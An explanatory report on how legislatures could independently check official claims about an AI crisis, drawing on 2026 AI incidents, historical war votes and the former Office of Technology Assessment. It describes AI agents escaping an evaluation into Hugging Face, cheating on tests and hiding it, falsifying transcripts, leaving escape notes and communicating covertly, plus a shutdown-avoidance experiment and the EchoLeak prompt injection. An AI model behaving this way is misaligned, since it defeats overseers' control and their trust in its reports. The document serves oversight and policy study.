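# How legislatures could check claims about an AI crisis for themselves

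## What must a legislature be able to check in an AI crisis?

An AI crisis is an event in which a government or company claims that an AI system, or a discovery made with one, threatens serious harm soon enough to need urgent public action. Lawmakers rarely see such an event for themselves. They hear the official account from the executive (a president or ministers, and the agencies under them) or from the developer (the company that built the system). An independent check is a test of that account by people whom neither the executive nor the developer selects, pays or can silence.

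Suppose that on a Monday a government tells its legislature that an AI system at a large developer has copied itself onto rented computers outside the company. The government asks for the power, by Friday, to shut down or take over any advanced AI system. Some of the evidence is secret and some is the developer's commercial property. Members get a two-hour briefing before they vote.

The case is hypothetical, but a bill in the US Congress comes fairly close to it. In July 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to cut off users or shut a system down. The Secretary would decide whether an incident justified the order, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Congress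 would get a report only after the order was issued, and the bill sets no deadline for it. The report would have to cover the Secretary's decision but need not include the logs or transcripts behind it, so Congress might not be able to check the official account even then.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two recent events. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Commerce Department had used export law against two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, argued that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed from AI systems. These facts are of several kinds, and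 different people hold them.

### The five claims in an official account

A request for emergency power depends on five claims, any of which can be wrong even if the others are right. Much of the evidence concerns AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. An agent's transcript records what it read, wrote and did, and often includes the reasoning it wrote out before acting.

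| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Activity logs, agent transcripts, records from the victim's computers | The developer, companies that deploy the system, the victim |
| Whether it is still going on | Live monitoring data, cloud companies' records, network traffic | The developer, cloud companies, intelligence agencies |
| How bad it could get | Tests on the model itself, classified analysis of targets and attackers | The developer, AI safety institutes with access, intelligence agencies |
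| Who or what caused it | Transcripts, training data, a re-run of the incident, staff interviews, classified analysis of suspects | The developer, intelligence agencies |
| Whether the requested power would help | The wording of the power, existing law, a map of where the system runs and who relies on it | Partly public; otherwise the developer, cloud companies and customers |

The best evidence of what happened in an AI crisis is also the most private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies the records that would reveal an incident's cause and finds that public incident databases, which rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, do not contain them. Companies may also delete these records or never store them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both it and OpenAI offered approved customers contracts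 under which they stored nothing. A legislature may therefore first need an order to preserve the evidence, well before anyone reads it. Under the Kill Switch bill, the emergency duty to preserve a system's monitoring data begins only when the Secretary issues an order.

Lawmakers need to read even complete logs sceptically, because AI agents can falsify parts of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined the Hugging Face break-in, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Lawmakers would also want to read government orders themselves, because summaries can lose detail. The bill's sponsors wrote that the Commerce Department had "shut down" the two Anthropic models, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would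 require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the department's order barred foreign nationals from using them.

It is harder to check whether the danger continues, because the developer may not know. OpenAI took at least a week after its agents first misbehaved to realise that its own models had carried out the hack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If a system has copied itself elsewhere, the developer's logs may not show what the copy did after it left. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use almost the same scenario as the one above, an unreleased model that escapes to rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it and which agency would be responsible. A legislature could put both questions to the executive on the first day. If the executive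 cannot name who is watching for the copy, it has little basis for saying whether the copy is still running.

The claim about how bad things could get is a forecast, and logs of past behaviour cannot settle it. With access to the model, testers can find out what it can do and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. Lawmakers also need evidence about which hostile groups could exploit the model and how well power grids or banks would withstand an attack. Much of that analysis is likely to be classified, which leaves the executive in control of who reads it. An honest check on severity would probably give a range rather than a single number, along with the assumptions that push it up or down. Mengesha and colleagues point out that even experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude.

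Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into flaws in how a developer built the system, conditions around it at the time, and errors in how the agent handled its task. Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. The public notices described the leak but left out the information needed to explain why the assistant complied. A legislature needs to know the cause because it changes the remedy. If a criminal steered the system, shutting down one company's model may only lead the criminal to use another. If the system acted against its developer's wishes with no outsider involved, the next question is whether it did so knowingly.

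*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misbehaviour, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew. An action is misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. A simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that was evading oversight would find a way round it. The deletion looks the same in both cases. The essay lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have harmless explanations, which justifies some patience before concluding that a system is misaligned. The next case may still not be harmless, since a capable system with bad aims would tend to act where it had a plausible excuse.

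Lawmakers can go furthest without anybody's permission in testing the last claim, that the requested power would help, because they have the wording of the power. The Kill Switch bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means probing a system for dangerous behaviour or weak safeguards.) The bill's sponsors justified the emergency power by citing an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That incident happened during an internal evaluation, so, as Tom's Hardware observed, an identical event would not appear to trigger the power. Any careful reader of the bill could have found this without a clearance or access to a model.

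Other parts of the claim do need technical facts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres. If it has spread, the authorities also need ways to find the copies and stop them acquiring more resources. Whether it has spread is close to decisive in the Monday scenario, because an order under the Kill Switch bill goes to the company that operates the system and earns at least $500 million a year from it, while the escaped copy runs on a cloud company's machines, which may well be outside the order's reach. A shutdown can also do damage where hospitals or utilities depend on the system. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) say it is still dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what it switches off and when it is justified.

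### What a check needs in order to work

The people doing the check therefore need access to the evidence itself, not just a summary. They also need the competence to understand it, independence from whoever made the claim, and enough time to finish before the legislature decides, or at least before the decision becomes hard to undo.

An experiment reported in the warning-shot essay shows what happens when any of these is missing. Models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though their instructions were to allow it. The researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked closer at what had seemed to be self-preservation and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they made clear that shutdown came first, the behaviour disappeared.

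A government might report the same behaviour from a system in public use, and a committee might send a team to find out whether the explanation is the same.

- Without access, the team sees a slide that reads "the model disabled its off switch". The sentence is true, and nothing on the slide reveals the conflicting instruction.
- Without competence, the team has the transcripts but does not think to re-run the model with the conflict removed. Volume alone can defeat a small staff: the three specialists on the Hugging Face case had about 1,300 very long transcripts, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable.
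- Without independence, somebody with a stake in the answer chooses which transcripts the team reads. A developer would rather the cause were a mistake, which is cheaper to fix. An executive in search of new powers may prefer the other answer.
- Without time, the team does everything right and reports three weeks after the vote.

Time is the first requirement that an emergency limits, and having less of it makes the other three harder to meet. METR's list of what outside investigators need includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry of this kind could take weeks or months, although a narrower first look could establish basic facts sooner. A legislature that must decide within days would have time only for the narrower inquiry.

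Time alone is not enough, however. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, Brennan Center for Justice, 2023) describes how Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011 on a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras that Boeing built along the border. Signs of technical trouble were visible by 2007, but oversight hearings apparently never addressed them. Congress seems to have relied on Boeing's testimony that the fence used proven technology. Throughout those six years, it had nobody on its own side to test the company's claims.

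### Who could do the checking

In the United States, the obvious candidates already work for Congress. Members have personal staff, and each committee has staff from both parties, who run hearings and draft bills. Nonpartisan support agencies serve the legislature as a whole. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions and writes background reports. It had 609 employees in 2015. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, had about 3,170 employees in 2020. They included a science and technology team that took on some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory body that Congress defunded in 1995. The Brennan Center found that staffers of both parties trust the support agencies, which counts considerably in favour of their independence. The candidates are weaker on competence and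 numbers. GAO lost nearly 35% of its staff between 1994 and 2015 and CRS more than 27%, and only about 2% of congressional staff hold PhDs.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before their release, for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have staff who can understand the evidence, and developers have given them access to unreleased models. The UK institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can attract such staff. An institute may be well placed to contradict a developer, but much less so to contradict the minister or secretary it answers to, because it is part of the executive.

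That difference matters more under some constitutions than others. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's or Germany's, the government normally commands a majority in the legislature, and the executive's civil servants play a larger part in developing policy than they do in the US, as Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute notes in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. A backbench member who doubts the executive's account of an AI crisis may find that most of the state's experts work for the executive. The US Congress is separate from the executive, drafts its own laws and can fund as many advisers as it likes. Where it has chosen not to fund them, it gets briefings from AI companies instead, so it depends on developers as well as the executive. Either kind of legislature can reduce its dependence. Germany, for example, kept its parliamentary technology assessment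 office, which published a study of generative AI six months after the launch of ChatGPT.

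## What could lawmakers check in past crises and in 2026?

Congress has twice voted for war partly on technical evidence that turned out to be wrong. In the second half of 2026 it faced two AI events in which companies and security agencies held nearly all the evidence. In three of these four cases, lawmakers had no access to the evidence itself. In the fourth, the 2002 vote on Iraq, the dissenting technical analysis was available in secure rooms on Capitol Hill, but few members went to read it.

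### Two votes for war

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the Maddox, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the Maddox and a second destroyer reported another attack, in darkness and bad weather. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes within hours and asked Congress for a resolution authorizing force in Southeast Asia. Congress passed it on 7 August, three days after the reported attack. The House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2. Johnson later treated the resolution as his authority for the Vietnam War.

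The second attack almost certainly never happened. Officials' main proof was a set of North Vietnamese messages intercepted by the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications. Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, reviewed the intercepts for a classified study that the agency released in 2005. He found that the supposed proof concerned the first fight and its aftermath, and that NSA staff had left nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of their reports to the administration. The omitted intercepts showed no attack under way. He thought the first misreading was an honest mistake that mid-level staff then covered up.

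Congress lacked both access to the evidence and time to examine it. Within hours, the commander on the scene had cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and he suggested a full evaluation before any further action. Congress did not learn of the cable until long after the vote. More time alone might not have helped, because even a senator who read every report on the Defense Secretary's desk would have seen only what the NSA had selected. Somebody outside the agency needed to see the intercepts that its staff had left out.

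The Iraq vote went wrong in a different way. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and CIA analysts believed it wanted them for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, judged that the tubes were probably for something else. Their dimensions matched those of a rocket Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. Both departments recorded their dissents in the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies that reached Congress on 1 October 2002. The House voted to authorise war on 10 October and the Senate in the early hours of the 11th.

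Members therefore had about nine days, and the people best able to judge the tubes had already judged them. The full estimate ran to more than 90 pages. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond its five-page summary. The summary mentioned the dissents, but most of the technical argument came later in the document. In the unclassified version, the CIA wrote only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. A member who relied on that version could not have known that they included the centrifuge experts. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

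Reading 90 pages takes an afternoon, so lack of time does not explain much. Congress lacked someone on its own side whose job was to tell busy members which dissent deserved weight, and why. The problem was a lack of competence more than a lack of access. A support agency with security-cleared specialists could probably have written a one-page explanation in a day.

### The Hugging Face incident

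Congress had months to look into the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chronology, as summarised in The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, begins on 12 May 2026, when agents under test first posted on an unauthorised message board. They gained internet access on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed the message board in late May but did not understand what it meant. The agents gained administrative access to OpenAI's systems on 26 June, and they found and used Hugging Face credentials between 10 and 12 July. OpenAI's security staff spotted unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. By then Hugging Face had already announced that somebody had hacked it.

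Members of Congress knew little of this when they first wrote to the company. The letter that 29 House Democrats sent on 10 August describes a single AI agent that "spent more than four days loose on the internet" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed report, and METR published its outside investigation with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. These showed that some 700 agents had taken part in the attack and that the trouble went back to May. If Congress had voted on an emergency power in early August, members would have been thinking of one runaway agent.

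The timeline below draws on letters published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), Casar (2026) and the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal (2026). It also draws on three news reports: *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) and *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

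| Date in 2026 | What members of Congress did | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, with no deadline | No outcome reported |
| 10 August | 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI to release its logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August | A reply dated 31 August, without the logs |
| 2 September | Casar called the reply insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September | No further reply reported |
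| 8 or 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican subcommittee chair, demanded documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October | No reply reported |
| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked seven questions, due on 24 September | No reply reported |
| 16 September | Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators by a researcher who had investigated the incident | Contents not public |
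| 30 September | Hawley's subcommittee held a public hearing and invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Testimony from outside experts; Altman declined |
| 2 December | The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on hacks by AI agents | Testimony from outside experts |

The House members' twelfth question asked for the instructions the agents had received, how the test rewarded them, and the agents' written reasoning. Those records could help distinguish misalignment from a mistake. The letter also asked whether any agent had left notes to help later models escape their constraints, as Reuters had reported. Staff who can write such questions have some technical competence, but they would need much more to interpret the answers.

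OpenAI's reply mostly directed the members to material that was already public: a conference talk, a blog post, the METR and Redwood investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar answered, "You have failed to release the logs like the letter asked." He listed nine matters that the company had left open, and they bear on most of the claims a legislature needs to test:

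- On whether the danger was over, OpenAI had not established that it knew of every unauthorised action, or accounted for the credentials and data that the agents took.
- On severity, it had not said how it classified the models under its own safety framework, or whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began.
- On cause, the task instructions and scoring incentives were still private, although both published reports described them.
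- On earlier incidents, it had given no count of the times its models had reached the internet without permission.

The list is Casar's interpretation of OpenAI's reply, and he had been pressing for hearings. But its items are specific enough for anyone to compare with the reply.

The company may have had a fair reason to refuse part of the request. The House members asked it to release the logs publicly, and logs of a real break-in can contain methods that other attackers could copy or flaws that nobody has fixed. Letting committee staff read them in private would have avoided most of that danger, but the members had few specialists to send and no power to compel access. Casar also criticized the outside investigation, which he said gave "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" to a limited period. The investigators therefore could not examine the message boards of May or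 the reported compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

Researchers revealed part of the story without OpenAI's permission. Blumenthal's letter cites their discovery of nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI's agents, which had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June and had cut off access. Because the website was public, a single competent committee investigator might have found the posts too. The discovery also gave Blumenthal a way to test OpenAI's account, since he could ask why the company had not disclosed something he already knew about.

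A developer can also not know what its systems have done. On 10 August, 22 House Democrats sent a parallel letter to Anthropic, whose models had hacked three companies during tests, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. In a follow-up to Anthropic published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar wrote that the company had admitted that the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If a committee had asked Anthropic in June whether its models had ever broken out of a test, the company might have given a wrong answer that it believed was true.

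Painter, of METR, gave senators their most precise figures at the September hearing. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, and that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the Hugging Face hack "just an offshoot" of a much more ambitious goal. His testimony improved on the August account, which described one agent, but it came from investigators who had seen only what OpenAI allowed them to see. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers did not know how many such incidents there were, because many might never become public.

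By December the argument had shifted to who was to blame. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the House Oversight Committee that the incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs. Others had described the agents as rogue. Both accounts can be true, but the first points to a duty of care for the companies that run tests as the remedy, and the second to controls on the models themselves.

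Agent logs would not resolve this. The Next Web said it would be more useful to ask why OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 8 July, who authorised the restart, and what happened to the warning from late May. According to Casar, the company's security systems had also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. The answers to those questions are probably in internal messages and a few employees' memories, and a company has little reason to disclose either voluntarily.

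Access was therefore the main failure in this case, and OpenAI's control over the outside investigation also weakened independence. Time was a less obvious problem. Congress had no deadline for a vote, but more than four months after OpenAI's admission, congressional committees were still relying on volunteers and the company's own publications.

### Why Congress relied on letters

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Since 1927, the Supreme Court has treated the power to compel evidence as part of Congress's power to legislate. But under most committees' rules, the chair or a majority of members must agree to issue a subpoena, so members of the minority party can usually only write letters.

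That was the position of the 29 House Democrats in August. A willing committee chair could have made AI chief executives testify under oath, though *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) presented the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, as the only person who could. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Altman over OpenAI's dealings with foreign regulators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). So Congress could have demanded the Hugging Face records. Hawley was in the majority and chaired a subcommittee, but he only invited Altman to testify and accepted the refusal, at least for the time being. Democrats will take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, which is 166 days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.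 They will then also control the power to subpoena, as *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes.

Many recipients of a subpoena comply or negotiate what they will hand over. If one refuses, Congress has three ways to enforce the subpoena, but none suits an emergency.

The first is a civil lawsuit. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed documents from the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising website. In March 2016, the full Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue him. A judge ordered him to comply in August, and the Supreme Court refused to intervene in September. The subcommittee waited almost a year for its documents, even though no senator had voted against the lawsuit.

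Congress can also ask the Justice Department to prosecute a witness for contempt. This can move faster, but it may punish the witness without producing the evidence. The House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol subpoenaed Stephen Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, in September 2021. Prosecutors charged him within two months, and he went to prison in 2024. The committee had dissolved by then without obtaining his testimony.

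The remaining method is for a chamber to arrest and hold a witness itself. Neither chamber has done so since the 1930s.

All three are harder to use against the executive. The Justice Department belongs to the executive and may decline to prosecute an official who followed the president's instructions. A lawsuit can take even longer than the one against Backpage. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021. A legislature with four days to decide about an escaped AI system could not wait for any of this. It would have to rely on the recipient's willingness to comply, or on disclosure duties it had already written into law.

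A credible threat of a subpoena can be enough, though. On 10 November 2026, members of the House majority were considering whether to subpoena Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Hendrix and Jackson record that he was due to give three House committees a transcribed interview on 1 December, three weeks later. The threat may not have been the only reason, since Huang was also at the centre of a scandal that worried both parties. Still, Congress moved much faster than it had over Hugging Face, apparently because the majority wanted answers more.

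State attorneys general were more willing to use legal compulsion. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August, ordering it to appear and produce records, and California's attorney general also issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Fifteen states also told the company to preserve evidence, The Next Web reported. Those orders may help Congress later, because a committee that gains subpoena power in January can obtain only records that still exist. Congress does not automatically receive the states' evidence, however, and prosecutors building a case may prefer not to share it.

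Germany gives the parliamentary minority more power. Its constitution obliges the Bundestag, the lower house, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one, and a quarter of that committee's members can generally require it to take particular evidence. The 29 signatories of the August letter were well short of a quarter of the US House, but the House Democrats together would easily have exceeded it. A rule like this would stop the governing party from deciding alone whether to hold an inquiry, though it would not make a reluctant company answer within a week. It would probably be most useful when lawmakers want to check the government's own account.

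### The encryption warning

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects bank transfers, private messages and government secrets. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer of 2026 at least three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had been telling the NSA and the AI safety institute CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

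The public heard about this in a single confusing week, which Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reconstructed:

- On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical.
- On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
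- On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said that the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer quantum-resistant standards.

A member of Congress who followed these statements closely could not have worked out how serious the problem was, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to, according to Caputo and colleagues. A lawmaker might also have wondered how Saturday's assurance about the newer standards fitted with Monday's theoretical attack on the same kind of encryption. The two announcements may well concern different discoveries, so both could be right, but nobody could confirm that from the public statements. In their joint statement, the companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

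There was a good reason for secrecy here. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and use it to break encryption, and a published method could also help criminals. But Caputo and colleagues report that the companies had also consulted the government about "what to disclose and when". In the Hugging Face case, readers could compare separate accounts from the victim, the developer and the outside investigators, whereas in the encryption case the executive's and the developers' accounts had become nearly the same. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed, after a briefing from the United States, that the discovery was new and valid. This gave the claim some support from abroad, but the agency is part of an allied country's executive and does not answer to Congress.

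Other companies heard before the public did. The eight that backed the NSA's call did so after private briefings, according to Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). The head of Cloudflare, one of the eight, confirmed that the company had been "briefed on something". No published report shows that any member of Congress received such a briefing, and neither of the two Axios articles on the affair mentions one. The House Oversight Committee held its hearing on AI hacks on the day of the NSA's notice. According to Johnson, members and witnesses there discussed incidents from the previous six months.

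Congress may have known something despite the silence. US law requires the executive to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, although it is debatable whether a company's disclosure about its own research counts as an intelligence activity. The head of the NSA had already briefed the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee on Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, as Government Executive (2026) reported in May. In November intelligence officials briefed committee staff and congressional leaders' aides on the Nvidia affair, but only "in broad terms", according to Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026). It would be a little surprising if no one on the intelligence committees had heard about the encryption findings by December. But those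 who knew would probably have been a handful of people who could not discuss the findings with colleagues or consult an outside cryptographer.

As far as the public record shows, lawmakers had no access to the evidence, although the executive had known for months and there was time to check it. With access, a few specialists might have checked the central claim fairly quickly, since the question of whether a mathematical weakness is real has a definite answer. Cryptographers had assessed Monday's theoretical attack within days, presumably because Anthropic had given them enough detail.

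A committee could have tested part of the claim without learning the secret. Its own cryptographer could encrypt a message using a version of the algorithm weakened by a much shorter key, and ask the company to decrypt it. If the company succeeded far faster than known methods allow, that would be good evidence of a weakness. The company would have to tell the cryptographer which algorithm to use, but it could keep its method secret. The test would be weaker evidence of how serious the weakness was, because an attack that works on short keys may be far too slow on the keys that banks use.

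How much a legislature needs to check for itself depends on what the executive wants to do. Following the advice to upgrade encryption required little trust. The US standards agency had published its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024, and the government already planned to adopt them, so switching earlier would be useful even if the warning proved exaggerated. The case for halting research is much harder to judge from outside, because it depends on how close the companies are to a practical attack, how likely a rival is to steal or repeat the work, and how much defenders would lose if the research stopped.

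Published accounts disagree on how firm the government's request was. VandeHei writes that the administration "asked" the companies to pause, while Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that the NSA told them to stop and was considering tighter restrictions. Congress would want to know which law allowed this if it was an order, or who had declined if it was a request. A committee could ask for the text of the request and the companies' replies without learning anything about the mathematics.

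## Would a revived Office of Technology Assessment be fast enough?

When Congress voted on Iraq in 2002, members had no advisers of their own to explain why the centrifuge experts' dissent mattered. Ten years earlier they could have asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a congressional support agency with its own scientists and engineers. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and some members have tried to revive it almost ever since.

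OTA's full reports usually took one to two years, which is too long when a vote is days away. But its staff could brief members or testify at short notice on subjects they already knew, and a revived office could do the same. In an AI crisis, it could probably test the reasoning in an official account within days, but it could not establish facts that only the developer's logs contain.

### How OTA worked

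Congress created OTA in 1972, partly because members felt outmatched. In the House debate that year, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that executive agencies' experts had Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) records. OTA's main product was the full assessment, a long study of a technology's likely effects and of what Congress could do about them. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical account for the conservative Heritage Foundation, counted 15 stages in producing one. The main ones were these:

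1. A committee chair asked for a study, sometimes on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. OTA's board or its director could also start one.
2. The board decided whether to go ahead. It consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and met about four times a year. Staff usually settled any disagreements with members' aides beforehand.
3. OTA assigned a small team, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, and hired outside experts to do much of the research.
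4. A panel of 12 to 20 people from industry, universities, labour and consumer groups met about three times to criticise the work.
5. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders reviewed the draft, including officials from the agencies concerned. The team decided which criticisms to accept.
6. The director approved the final text and sent it to the board, which took about two weeks to clear it for release.

A full Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) report ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000 in the early 1980s. It set out options without recommending one. OTA had about 145 permanent staff in 1984, and its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995. It produced about 750 publications in all, including many shorter papers.

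Nobody seems to have kept systematic figures on how long assessments took, but press reports at the time put the usual length at 18 months to two years. Shorter work was faster because it didn't need the board's approval. In practice any member could ask for a background paper, a workshop or a briefing, and the director could spend up to $30,000 on a question without asking the board. Analysts also testified at hearings and talked informally with committee staff. They could often answer quickly because they had just spent a year on the subject, so OTA's speed depended on picking the right subjects in advance.

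OTA also had legal powers that are still in the statute. Executive agencies must give it information when it asks. Its board can issue subpoenas by majority vote, but the 12 voting members are split evenly between the parties, so neither party could issue one alone. A subpoena from the board would probably be as slow to enforce as one from a committee. The statute forbids OTA to run laboratories or test facilities, so a revived office would have to pay somebody else to test an AI model.

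### The missile-defence studies

The best test of OTA's ability to check an executive's technical claims began in March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". Much of the evidence was secret, and most of the people who understood it worked for the Defense Department, the weapons laboratories or their contractors. This was fairly similar to an AI crisis, except that Congress had years to decide.

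OTA's first response was a background paper by Ashton Carter, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became Secretary of Defense. He held higher clearances than almost anyone on the committees' staffs, and he spent three days at a weapons laboratory learning about a secret X-ray laser. Two senators asked OTA to publish his findings before a hearing, and it did so on 24 April 1984, the day before. OTA's director, John Gibbons, told the senators that a successful defence using lasers and similar weapons was too unlikely for the public to count on or the government to base policy on.

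The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing numerous errors. Gibbons sent it to three outside reviewers along with the department's criticisms, and kept it in circulation when they supported it. An adviser who worked for the executive would have found it much harder to do that. But the paper had weaknesses. It cost $29,700, just under the amount that required the board's approval, and the board never reviewed it. Carter had been associated with a group that campaigned against SDI. Warner complained that the three reviewers were also unsympathetic to missile defence, and that OTA had published sensitive material after only an informal security check.

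OTA took more care with its later work on SDI. It published a full assessment in 1985, but SDI was then so new that there was no specific design to examine. Congress therefore ordered a second study in the spending law for 1986, with classified and unclassified versions, and asked in particular whether anyone could write the software. OTA's 18-member panel included known critics of SDI as well as executives from defence contractors and a weapons scientist who later became the SDI programme's chief scientist. The staff held one workshop on how the Soviet Union might respond and another on software.

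The software finding in the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) rested on an argument that a member of Congress could follow without a security clearance. Large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and repair. A missile defence would have to work the first time, against an attack that nobody could rehearse realistically. OTA therefore saw a "significant probability" that in a real war the system would suffer a catastrophic failure, which it defined as a loss of at least 90% of performance. Programme officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that the armed forces had deployed earlier systems, such as the Minuteman missile, without testing them as a whole.

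OTA also found that the programme's officials had made no serious study of what would happen if both superpowers put comparable defences in space, in which case each might gain by striking first. OTA needed access to learn this, but it did not need to do better calculations than the Defense Department. An adviser in an AI crisis could ask similar questions, such as whether anyone had tested the proposed shutdown on a system that had already spread.

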